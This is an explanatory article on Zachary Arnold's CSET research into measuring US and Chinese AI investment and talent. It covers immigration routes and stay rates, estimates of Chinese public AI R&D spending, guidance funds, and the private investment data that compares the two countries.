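# Zachary Arnold on measuring AI investment and capability in the United States and China

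## Zachary Arnold's career and the questions he worked on

Zachary Arnold is a lawyer turned policy researcher who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and ran its public data platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Most of his work there, nearly all of it written with colleagues, is about how outsiders can estimate how much China and the United States put into artificial intelligence, and what those estimates show about which country is ahead. This is difficult because investors often don't disclose the price of a deal, and budget documents seldom separate AI from other research. The results also depend a good deal on what the researcher decides to count.

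Arnold earned a degree in social studies at Harvard and a law degree at Yale, where he edited the *Yale Law Journal*. Before joining CSET, he clerked on the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, practised law at Latham & Watkins and made documentary films, according to CSET's *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*, the page for the platform's launch event. He joined CSET as a research fellow and wrote about investment, immigration and AI safety. He also held a fellowship with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He was ETO's analytic lead and later its project lead. CSET now lists him as an alumnus.

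CSET opened in January 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers study how new technologies affect security and write for policymakers, and for the first two years they concentrated on AI and advanced computing. ETO turns the data behind that research into tools that anyone can use. The main ones cover different things:

- The Country Activity Tracker counts AI research, patents and investment, country by country.
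- PARAT, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, does something similar for companies' AI research and development.
- The Map of Science lets users explore the world's scientific and technical research by topic.
- The Research Almanac gives headline figures on research output and growth for countries, institutions and companies.
- The Supply Chain Explorer sets out the inputs and firms that go into making advanced computer chips.

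### Four things that "AI investment" can mean

Arnold's work separates four quantities that arguments about who is winning in AI often combine. Government research and development (R&D) spending funds grants or laboratory budgets, and the state gets knowledge in return. It excludes the AI systems that ministries and armies buy. Government equity investment buys the state a share in a company. In China, much of this investment passes through guidance funds, which are public-private funds that seek a financial return while serving industrial policy. Adding a guidance fund's capital to a research budget therefore mixes money the state hopes to get back with money it will not recover, and may count private partners' money as the state's.

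Private investment covers venture capital, private equity and mergers. This money doesn't always fund research, since the buyer in a merger pays the company's former owners. Money is an input to capability, which is what a country's AI can do and how well its firms and agencies use it. Two countries can get very different results from the same sum.

Arnold's early work shows how easily the choice of measure can change which country appears to have the advantage. In September 2019, he and three colleagues repeated a press figure that China had attracted 60 percent of global AI investment between 2013 and 2018. A year later, CSET's own count, in a report he co-wrote, put American companies' share of disclosed investment in privately held AI firms at 64 percent for 2019. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other because they cover different periods and use different definitions.

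### Counting people

Skilled people are another input, and they were Arnold's first subject at CSET. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) found that estimates of the world's AI workforce ranged from about 22,000 people to over 700,000. The lower figure came from the Canadian company Element AI, which counted only researchers with doctorates. The higher came from the data firm Diffbot, which apparently included people with basic machine-learning skills. They found no credible figure for China alone. Element AI had relied on LinkedIn, which has few Chinese users, and Diffbot had little access to the Chinese internet. Remco Zwetsloot, the lead author, and his colleagues instead used data on people with graduate training in computer science and engineering, for whom better records exist.

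The United States relied heavily on foreigners by that measure. They made up 59 percent of the computer scientists with doctorates working in the country, and 62 percent of the doctoral students in computing fields in 2017 were foreigners without permanent residence. The evidence for a talent shortage was weaker, because it came from job advertisements, salaries and employers' complaints. Zwetsloot and colleagues supported their claim that foreign recruits do not crowd out Americans by citing interviews with executives, who have an interest in a larger pool of applicants.

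They recommended fixing immigration first, because domestic training takes years to produce results. For the longer term they wanted more computer science in schools, tax relief for on-the-job training and better access to computing power for universities. They also asked the government to find out how many AI specialists it employs.

In the same month Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019), in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, worked out which legal routes AI workers use. They combined agency data with their own rough judgement of how many entrants had serious AI skills:

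| Route | New entrants a year | In technical fields | With significant AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional Practical Training (OPT), work permission for foreign students and recent graduates | 275,000 | 145,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| H-1B, temporary visa for skilled workers | 108,000 | 80,000 | Several thousand |
| J-1, for visiting scholars, interns and trainees | 300,000 | 50,000–75,000 | A few thousand |
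| L-1, for transfers within multinational companies | 30,000–50,000 | 10,000–15,000 | About a thousand |
| O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability" | 10,000–15,000 | One or two thousand | A few hundred |
| Employment-based green card (permanent residence) | 64,000 | 30,000–35,000 | A few thousand |

The last column distinguishes only thousands from tens of thousands, but that is enough to show that OPT, though much less well known than the H-1B, brought in the most AI workers. OPT also improves a graduate's chances of getting an H-1B. Most private employers must compete for 85,000 new H-1B places a year, which the government awards by lottery. A science or engineering graduate on OPT can work for up to three years and so enter the lottery up to three times. Intel estimated that without OPT it could hire only 30 percent of the highly skilled graduates it was then hiring.

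The next bottleneck is the green card. The law allows about 140,000 employment-based cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and a 7 percent cap per country holds back Indian applicants most. Large companies can bear the cost and delay of the immigration process, but most startups cannot. Arnold and colleagues cited a study by researchers at Cornell and the University of California, San Diego, which found that foreign PhDs who need a visa are as likely as Americans to apply for startup jobs and get offers, but 56 percent less likely to work at a startup. Immigrants also start many AI companies. In a 2020 study that Arnold co-wrote, 66 percent of the "most promising" American AI startups had at least one immigrant founder, as CSET later told the National Academies, though Forbes and outside experts had chosen which startups counted as promising.

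To address these bottlenecks, the paper recommends that Congress exempt AI graduates and researchers from the H-1B and green card caps and abolish the per-country ceiling. It also recommends that the administration leave OPT alone and implement a 2016 rule that would have let foreign founders stay and build companies.

### How many stay

All of this assumes that foreign students stay in the country after graduating. Zwetsloot, Arnold and their co-authors tested the assumption in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (December 2019), for which CSET compiled the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at American universities. About 90 percent of the international students took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed at least five years. The rate exceeded 90 percent for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan and fell to around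 75 percent for Europeans. Of those who left, fewer than one in five went to China.

The finding is solid for the people it covers, but they are a small share of international graduates. By the same paper's count, American universities produced about 3,000 international PhDs in AI-related fields each year and 44,000 international master's graduates, whose later careers no government survey followed. A five-year rate calculated in 2019 also describes people who graduated by 2014, before the visa restrictions that worried the authors. They saw no sign of decline, but it was probably too early to see one, and their warning was about what might happen later. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) highlighted their argument that even a short-lived rise in other countries' appeal could have lasting effects, because talent and innovation attract each other and a research centre that forms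 abroad tends to keep growing.

Other countries were certainly trying. Huang and Arnold (2020), in *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent*, compared American rules with those of Britain, Canada, France and Australia. They took four kinds of migrant (students, workers, internationally recognised experts and founders), asked the practical questions each would ask, and answered them from government websites, with practitioners checking the results. All four competitors had passed major reforms within five years; the United States had not. Canada could issue a work permit in two weeks and set no annual limit. None of the four capped permanent residence, while Huang and Arnold put the wait for an Indian applicant in the United States at 89 years. (*Keeping Top AI Talent* had cited an estimate of about 50 years for an Indian AI PhD. Both are projections from a queue, and few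 people would stand in it to the end.)

Huang and Arnold also found weaknesses in the competing countries' policies. Entrepreneur visas had mostly failed because of vague tests of business success or slow processing. In Australia, up to 56 percent of graduates on the post-study visa were out of work or working outside their field. Huang and Arnold wanted the United States to create an entrepreneur visa that avoided the other countries' mistakes, and they also recommended a more flexible temporary work visa and more opportunities for permanent residence. They compared only rules, and acknowledged that people also choose a country for its salaries, its universities and the life they expect to lead there.

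### The security objection

The serious argument against this programme is that admitting Chinese students trains a rival's engineers and lets in some spies. Around 120,000 Chinese students were in American science and engineering programmes in 2021, up from 30,000 in 2005. The director of the FBI had testified that almost every field office saw "nontraditional collectors" of technology in academic settings, and Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn wanted to ban Chinese students from science and engineering.

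Zwetsloot and Arnold answered in a 2021 essay hosted by CSET. They granted that the threat was real and described recent arrests, but noted that a former head of US counterintelligence put the bad actors at perhaps one in a thousand. They argued that a ban would miss most of what needs protecting, because almost 90 percent of American R&D happens outside universities, and that students the United States turned away could learn the same things in Britain, Japan or Australia. Since about 85 percent of Chinese-born science and engineering PhDs stayed five years or more, a student's arrival was usually a gain for the United States and a loss for China.

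Instead of a ban, they proposed refusing visas to people with close ties to the Chinese military, making better use of open-source intelligence, building new research security institutions and getting allies to do the same. Arnold had already taken this position in 2019, when he and his colleagues called immigration policy "too blunt an instrument" against technology theft.

The reply is persuasive about a blanket ban but weaker on how much risk remains without one. One in a thousand of 120,000 is still about 120 people, and the ratio doesn't measure how much damage each could do. Arnold and colleagues were more cautious on this point in the 2019 paper, where they conceded that many screening measures are secret, so nobody could show from public sources that they fail. The point about Britain and Japan also depends on those countries continuing to let people in. The argument rests mostly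 on the stay rate, which can change.

### Stay rates and policy in 2025 and 2026

So far it has held up, at least over five years. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched science and engineering dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with their authors' later publications, and used the affiliations on those papers to see who had moved abroad. About 10 percent of graduates had left after five years and 25 percent after fifteen. Among AI graduates, between 20 and 30 percent had left after fifteen years. The overall rates have been stable for decades.

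Those percentages include American graduates, however. If nearly all the leavers are foreign, roughly a quarter of the foreign scientists have left after five years and as many as half after fifteen. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation in *Keeping Top AI Talent* that stay rates would remain high after year five. But according to OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage*, a later CSET study found that 77 percent of the international science and engineering PhDs who graduated between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017, and at least 65 percent of every class. Both methods are biased. The CSET study used a government survey that reaches fewer people abroad, while Shvadron and colleagues could follow only scientists who kept publishing. The five-year figure looks reliable on either method, but the long-run one is still uncertain.

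Shvadron and colleagues also found evidence against the complaint that the United States gains nothing by training other countries' scientists. After a graduate leaves the United States, American patent holders still account for about half of the world's patent citations to that person's new work, down from 70 percent before the move. The destination country's share rises only from 2 to 10 percent.

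Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. The ten matter more to China than their number suggests, since one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The stay rate can hold at 87 percent even if fewer researchers arrive, and Sheehan and Zhuang worried more about those who never come. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent.

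American policy has moved away from what Arnold recommended. In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. A federal judge ruled against the fee the following June in a suit by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reported. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

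If the 2019 estimates of who uses which route still roughly hold, a second proposal matters more for AI. Under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, a student's first period of OPT would cost $70,000 and any later one $30,000, for a total of $100,000 if a graduate also took the science and engineering extension. DHS wants to combat fraud and protect American workers. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Shen (2026) accepts that the fraud is serious but objects that the fee is unrelated to the programme's running costs and would fall almost entirely on honest students, schools and employers. The stay-rate studies cannot yet show how many graduates such fees would drive away, because the most recent class that Shvadron and colleagues could follow for five years graduated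 in 2019.

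## How much the Chinese government spends on AI

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, told an Air Force Association breakfast that China had spent $12 billion on "artificial intelligence systems" in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson published no method, but the $70 billion figure was widely repeated in Washington, as MIT Technology Review reported. Commentators described it as public R&D spending, though Jamieson had not said that the money was the government's or that it paid for research. A July 2019 article in *The Hill*, for instance, compared it with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

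Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tested this popular form of the claim. They concluded with low to moderate confidence that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI R&D in 2018, and with moderate to high confidence that it was not spending tens of billions a year. These findings address the commentators' claim but not the general's, because a total that included surveillance systems and company spending could have been far larger than the research budget without contradicting the brief.

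### The calculation for 2018

China's published accounts do not list AI spending separately, so Acharya and Arnold took the main categories of research funding in the Ministry of Finance's accounts and multiplied each by the share that might plausibly go to AI. For civilian research, they estimated that share from a programme whose projects they could examine.

| Kind of R&D | Total (billion yuan) | Share assumed to be AI | AI R&D (billion yuan) | AI R&D (billion dollars) |
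|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Defence | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| All | Up to 622 | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

To estimate spending on basic research, they used 2018 grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the grants' titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 matches, which accounted for 3.1 percent of the money. The share was similar in the foundation's own accounts, where 1.2 percent of its main grant programme went to AI, or 3.2 percent with "automation" included.

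Applied research was harder. Acharya and Arnold turned to the National Key R&D Programs, through which the central government invites proposals for specific practical projects. They reviewed 40 funding calls, issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects. Because the sub-projects carried no AI label, the authors applied two keyword tests:

- The generous test accepted a sub-project if its description, or that of the programme it belonged to, used words such as "intelligent", "smart", "robot" or "autonomous". It found 85 sub-projects.
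- The strict test required the sub-project's own description to mention artificial intelligence, intelligent systems or controls, or a specific AI method. It found 22.

The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that each programme divided its money equally among its sub-projects. On that assumption, AI's share of the funding was 3 percent under the strict test and 13 percent under the generous one. They rounded the upper figure down to 10 percent because many of the sub-projects counted under the generous test involved robotics or "smart" infrastructure and probably spent much of their money on hardware.

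China does not publish its defence R&D budget. The Ministry of Finance reported 832.7 billion yuan of science and technology spending in 2018 but did not itemise 308.8 billion of it. Following a 2014 study by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, Acharya and Arnold supposed that the unitemised spending might be military and that about 60 percent of it was R&D. They had no evidence that the armed forces favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies, so they assumed that 1 to 10 percent of this military R&D spending went to AI.

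### How far to trust the range

The AI share of applied research accounts for almost 60 percent of the gap between the low and high totals. Defence accounts for nearly all the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how researchers interpret short project descriptions containing words like "smart". If Acharya and Arnold had kept the 13 percent for applied research, their upper total would have been about $10 billion.

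The true figure could also be below the lower total. Even the low defence estimate treats all the unitemised money as military, which Acharya and Arnold thought highly unlikely. Sun and Cao studied only central government money, whereas most of the unitemised spending in 2018 was local. (The brief's footnote divides it into 88 billion yuan of central and 300 billion of local spending, which adds up to more than 308.8 billion.) Without defence, the low total falls to $1.7 billion. It would fall further if the rest of China's applied research was less devoted to AI than the programmes in the sample. Acharya and Arnold labelled the total "very low certainty" and asked readers to take only an order of magnitude from it.

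The ceiling is more reliable because it hardly depends on keywords. The civilian and presumed military R&D in the calculation comes to roughly 622 billion yuan. At the brief's exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar, $20 billion of AI research would have been about 22 percent of that total, and $70 billion about 78 percent. Acharya and Arnold made a similar argument from the $63 billion of R&D that China openly reported. They argued that spending tens of billions on AI would mean either that AI received far more than other strategic technologies or that China was hiding a lot of research. Both were unlikely, in their view, because China was investing heavily in many technologies and its officials were under pressure to raise research spending, which gave them more reason to exaggerate it than to conceal it.

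The comparison with the United States is much looser. For fiscal 2020 the American government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon, which is the same order of magnitude as the Chinese estimate. However, Acharya and Arnold had not analysed American spending in depth. The American figures were plans for a later year than the Chinese estimate, and the Pentagon's figure had been only about $1.4 billion the year before. The American figures also covered only federal money, while the Chinese accounts included local governments. The comparison is good enough to reject the idea that China was spending ten times as much as the United States, but not to show which government spent more.

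Some press coverage went further. MIT Technology Review reported that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military research, then corrected the article to be more cautious about the military estimate. The Next Web (2019) concluded from the brief that China was probably outspending the United States on AI research overall. The range supports neither conclusion. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* pointed out that a low estimate would undercut calls for more American investment. A month earlier, the National Security Commission on AI, a government-commissioned panel led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had reported that China was investing more.

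### A stricter count

Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, published a much smaller number in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They looked for Chinese civilian spending that could fairly be compared with the American federal figure, and counted only central government money that focused on AI, paid for R&D and was likely to materialise. They found $138 million for 2018: $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the National Key R&D Programs and $82 million from a large state project on next-generation AI. Only the science foundation figure was fully comparable, because the records for the other two left out sponsors or actual payments.

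The $138 million is compatible with the billions in the 2019 brief because it covers only the projects Colvin and colleagues identified, with no extrapolation to the whole country. On the same basis, they put CSET's findings at $211 million to $452 million. Most of the remaining difference came from the definition of AI. They used the American government's budget categories, which exclude robotics, large-scale data analysis and several other fields from AI. A keyword search of the National Key R&D Programs gave them 61 candidate projects, but after reading the descriptions they classed only 11 as mainly AI. They found that AI received 0.7 percent of the programmes' money, compared with CSET's 3 to 13 percent.

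That is a serious problem for the keyword method. Applying Colvin and colleagues' shares to the Ministry of Finance's totals would put Chinese spending on civilian AI research at only about half a billion dollars, less than a third of the brief's low estimate. But their definition is narrow. In the American budget for fiscal 2020, it captured $654 million of AI research and missed another $319 million in other categories, about a third of what the American government regards as AI work.

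Colvin and colleagues would reject the extrapolation, because they concluded that nobody could make a credible national estimate from public data. The two programmes that publish enough data to analyse in full made up only about 10 percent of China's non-defence R&D. Both research teams had also chosen programmes where they knew AI work existed, which probably biases any national estimate upwards. These problems weaken the "few billion" estimate, but if that estimate is too high, spending in the tens of billions is even less likely.

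### Guidance funds

Much of the alarm about Chinese spending came from the very large announced sizes of guidance funds. When Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund in 2018, for example, commentators compared it with annual American research budgets.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how a central or local government agency creates a guidance fund, sets a fundraising target and contributes part of the capital from its budget. The agency usually hopes to raise 70 to 80 percent from other investors, whose money Chinese officials call "social capital". To attract them, it may give up some of its own return or agree to absorb their losses. The fund then buys stakes in companies, pays for projects such as factories, or invests in other funds that do so. Despite the name, much social capital comes from state-owned companies and banks.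 Acharya and Arnold left guidance funds out of their R&D estimate because companies can spend the money on any part of their business.

They did make a separate estimate of how much the funds invested in AI companies, in four steps:

1. They identified 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other emerging technologies, with combined targets of $628 billion.
2. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which left at most $209 billion.
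3. China's national semiconductor fund had invested about 20 percent of its capital a year, an unusually fast pace. At that rate the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018.
4. Most of the funds covered many technologies. Acharya and Arnold assumed that 5 to 20 percent of the money went to AI, about twice the share they had found in research programmes. The result was $2 billion to $8 billion.

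They chose generous assumptions throughout and suspected that the true amount was lower. Colvin and colleagues reasoned that guidance funds could not have invested more in Chinese AI companies in 2018 than the total venture investment recorded in commercial databases, about $6 billion. But that limit holds only if the databases capture state money. According to The Next Web (2026), the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index warns that private investment data "likely understates" Chinese spending because it leaves out guidance funds.

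The 2021 study examined how well guidance funds worked, using hundreds of Chinese-language audits, policies, interviews and market reports. According to the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO, there were 1,741 of these funds by early 2020. Together they aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) and had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43 percent of their target.

Guidance funds also had trouble investing the money they raised. In a 2018 spot-check of provincial venture funds, China's National Audit Office found that one in six had never invested in anything. Many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Some funds were run by officials with little investment experience, who preferred safe, mature businesses to the startups they were meant to support. According to 2018 figures, only about a quarter of guidance fund investments went to companies at the seed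 or start-up stage. Even the first phase of the national semiconductor fund, which officials held up as a model, attracted no private capital.

Luong and colleagues nevertheless warned against dismissing the funds. Private investors often want returns sooner than a new technology can provide them, but a guidance fund can wait. In the city of Weifang, officials built a fund around a company that had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but couldn't afford to mass-produce it. The fund supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt for a production line. Funds could also help companies obtain land, staff and permits. The better funds were hiring professional managers and relaxing rules that forced them to invest locally.

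By the end of 2021, Zero2IPO's database listed 1,849 funds. Only 26 percent had reached their fundraising targets, and only 34 percent had made even one recorded investment. That is far worse than the audit's one in six, although many of the funds were still raising money and the database covers only public deals. Funds in the richer coastal regions did better than those in the north-east. A big-data fund launched in 2016 in Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, was supposed to attract at least 100 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had championed the industry moved to another post in 2017, and by 2021 the database showed no investments by the fund.

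The companies that received state money seem to have done rather well. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that government funds backed AI firms with weaker early signs of promise than private funds did, but that these firms then grew faster. Private investors also tended to follow the government's money. The comparison doesn't prove that officials chose well, because weaker firms may grow faster from a lower base, but it does count against the view that the money was mostly wasted.

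### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The 2018 estimate is now history. More recent figures are much larger, but most of them measure something other than government R&D.

The AI Index estimates that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. That averages about $7.7 billion a year, close to the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for 2018. But most of the funds date from 2015 or later, so annual investment in recent years was probably well above $8 billion. Either Acharya and Arnold's 2019 estimate was too low, despite their generous assumptions, or the index counts more companies as AI firms.

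Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China's AI capital expenditure would be $84 billion to $98 billion that year, including $56 billion from the government, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Capital expenditure pays for things like data centres and equipment, and most of it is not research. The figure has already begun to change meaning, much as Jamieson's did, and VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* describes it as spending on "AI development programs".

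State and company money are also hard to separate. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites an estimate by Renmin University researchers that companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, but their list includes China's three big telecoms operators, which the state controls. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. This is corporate spending, so adding it to a state total would again mix company money with state money.

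Announced programmes need the same care as guidance fund targets:

- A national AI investment fund launched in 2025 has 60 billion yuan, which it will presumably invest over several years. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) also describes a reported plan to put around 2 trillion yuan into AI data centres over five years, but the details were not settled.
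- In September 2025 China was preparing a 500 billion yuan financing scheme for emerging sectors, with money from three state policy banks. AI was only one of those sectors, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that 150 billion yuan would come from the agricultural bank, largely for rural infrastructure.

American totals can be misleading in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, but that figure combines research grants with contracts, which can include purchases.

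None of these figures updates the 2018 estimate, because none isolates government R&D. The closest current number is the Chinese government's total science and technology spending, which reached 1.32 trillion yuan in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). If that is the same series Acharya and Arnold used, the budget has grown by almost 60 percent since 2018. That growth would raise their range to about $3 billion to $13 billion even if AI's share of spending had stayed the same, and the share has almost certainly risen. The argument for the ceiling is also weaker now. If R&D is still the same proportion of the science budget, $20 billion of AI research would have taken up about 14 percent of government R&D spending in 2025, compared with 22 percent in 2018.

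## Private AI investment and what it shows about national advantage

Governments now rely on private companies for most of their AI software, so research budgets leave out much of what a country puts into AI. In September 2020, Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang published *Tracking AI Investment*, a CSET report on the money that investors had put into privately held AI companies since 2015. They found, with moderate to high confidence, that the United States had the world's largest market for such investment. According to CSET's summary, they saw little evidence that China was narrowing the gap.

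### What the count includes

The venture capital, private equity and merger deals in the count come from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv. The count includes state-owned companies if their shares are not traded on an exchange. It excludes listed companies and any company's spending on its own research, which leaves out most of the AI work at Google and Microsoft in the United States, and at Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. It also excludes government grants and loans.

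Researchers must also decide what counts as an AI company, a judgment Arnold and his co-authors called "inherently subjective". The Emerging Technology Observatory, which continues the series, takes a deliberately broad approach, according to the documentation for its *Country AI Activity Metrics*. It may therefore count some companies that others would not call AI firms, and still miss some that they would.

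Many deals have no published price. The 2020 report estimated that the true market, including these deals, could be twice the disclosed total. In the later series, CSET gives each such deal the median value of similar deals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025). This is a cautious choice, because a few very large deals pull the average far above the median. In 2025, the average AI venture deal was worth $35.8 million and the median $5 million, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. But the average would be a poor substitute, because companies like to announce large funding rounds, so the undisclosed deals are probably smaller than the disclosed ones.

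### How the American lead changes with the measure

Arnold published the national figures in *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, a Brookings article he wrote alone. The table gives them for 2019, with growth since 2015 in brackets. The last two columns are derived from his numbers.

| Measure | United States, 2019 | China, 2019 | US-to-China ratio, 2015 | US-to-China ratio, 2019 |
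|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed investment | $25.2 billion (+194%) | $5.4 billion (+71%) | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Estimated total investment | $47.5 billion (+228%) | $7.2 billion (+102%) | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Number of deals | 1,412 (+36%) | 297 (+324%) | 15 | 4.8 |

The United States widened its lead over China in the dollar value of AI investment, but China was quickly catching up in the number of deals, which rose from about 70 in 2015 to 297 in 2019. The finding that China was not narrowing the gap therefore holds for the value of investment but not for the number of companies finding investors.

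CSET's estimates for undisclosed deals make the American lead look larger because they add 89 percent to the American figure and only 32 percent to the Chinese one. Acquisitions outside China may have been worth more than venture capital over the five years, and including them also significantly reduces China's share. Some of the money behind the American lead therefore went to companies' former owners rather than into research.

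The American lead almost disappears in one field, security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition. Between 2015 and 2019, American companies in this field attracted $6.1 billion in disclosed investment and Chinese companies $5.6 billion. But the estimated totals are $11.8 billion and $5.8 billion, and there were 399 American deals and only 50 Chinese ones. The average Chinese deal was worth about $111 million, so the near parity in disclosed investment reflects a small number of very large deals.

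The choice of year matters too. CSET reported that disclosed investment in China roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell back to "near-2015 levels". In Arnold's table, which draws on the same data, 2019 investment is 71 percent above 2015. That growth implies about $3.2 billion in 2015, and a fivefold rise would have brought investment to about $16 billion in 2017. The two descriptions are compatible if "near" is relative to the peak, since the 2019 figure of $5.4 billion was much closer to the 2015 level than to the 2017 level.

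This also means that the American lead was unusually large in 2019. Arnold's article gives security and biometrics as a percentage of each country's total for the five years, and from this the disclosed totals work out to roughly $87 billion for the United States and $43 billion for China. The lead over the whole period was still large, at about two to one, but less than half the ratio for 2019 alone.

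Investment was growing quickly outside the United States and China. Israeli companies attracted $3.1 billion in 2019, more than half the Chinese total. Arnold concluded that American policymakers should treat AI as a worldwide development in which allies had much to offer.

### Chinese investors in American companies

People in Washington also worried that Chinese investors were investing in American AI companies to obtain technology. Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang found that disclosed Chinese investors took part in 2 percent of investments in American AI companies in 2019, or about 28 deals, down from a peak of 5 percent in 2016. When these investors invested abroad, they showed no preference for companies relevant to defence, though CSET had only low to moderate confidence in that finding.

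The 2 percent is a share of deals rather than money, because most deals have several investors who rarely reveal what each one paid. It is also probably too low, since it misses undisclosed investors and generally assigns an organisation to the country of its headquarters, so it could miss a Chinese investor working through a foreign subsidiary. Arnold accepted that some Chinese investors clearly go abroad to acquire sensitive technology. The figure supports his view that Chinese investors were a small part of the market, but even a few deals can do serious damage if they involve companies with such technology.

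### Investment since 2019

ETO now publishes the investment data through its Country Activity Tracker, which Arnold helped to design. The newest edition of the series covers 2016 to 2025 and appears in Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). It still leaves out listed companies, internal research and infrastructure. Its figures are not a direct continuation of the 2019 table because they come from Crunchbase alone and Our World in Data converts them to 2021 dollars. CSET's estimates for undisclosed deals typically make up about 40 percent of the total.

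Other data for 2025 show a much wider gap than Arnold found. The OECD counts $194 billion of venture capital for American AI firms and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 14 to 1. The Bamboo Works reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts American private investment at about 20 times China's. The OECD uses a different database and excludes most acquisitions, which should, if anything, make China look better than in the CSET count.

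A few deals account for much of this investment. The five largest in the world totaled nearly $63 billion in 2025. But even if all five went to American firms, the rest of the American total would be more than nine times China's.

Definitions may explain a little more of the gap. The OECD notes that AI's share of Chinese venture capital has stayed fairly flat largely because other sectors grew, and it counts "mobility and autonomous vehicles" among those other sectors. Arnold and his co-authors had found Chinese AI investment concentrated in transportation. A broader definition would probably raise the Chinese figure, but not plausibly by a factor of 14.

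### What a technological lead is worth

In March 2021 Arnold testified to a commission that advises Congress. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), Arnold looked beyond money to what the United States would gain from a lead in technology. Experts believed that the country and its allies were ahead in many fields relevant to defence. Arnold argued that even if China trailed in every technology, the United States might gain no significant military or geopolitical advantage.

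Arnold began with the limits of the evidence. China had surprised observers in fields as different as genome editing and military aviation, its armed forces were secretive, and much of what it published was not translated. China had invested heavily in following American science, but the United States had made no similar effort to follow Chinese science. Any ranking of the two countries is therefore uncertain, and poor information can hide Chinese weaknesses as easily as strengths.

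The next premise was that leads can vanish quickly. China's best facial recognition systems used deep learning methods that had come into wide use only a few years earlier, so expertise in older methods had given little protection. But Arnold expected leads in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and jet engines to last longest, because they depend on skills that engineers acquire through years of practice.

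He then pointed out that no country controls everything its technologies depend on. American drug companies used Chinese ingredients, and American chipmakers relied on sales in China to pay for research. A country may make the better product and still be vulnerable to a rival that supplies one of the parts or buys much of the output. China's leaders understood this, he said, and encouraged such dependence where it gave them leverage.

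A commercial lead helps national defence only if the government can buy the technology, adapt it and put it to use. The investment data gave some grounds for concern about this. Over five years, American companies focused on military, public safety and government uses attracted $623 million in disclosed investment, about 1 percent of the American total. Chinese companies of the same kind attracted $26 million, but there were signs that China could field new weapons quickly and commandeer private firms.

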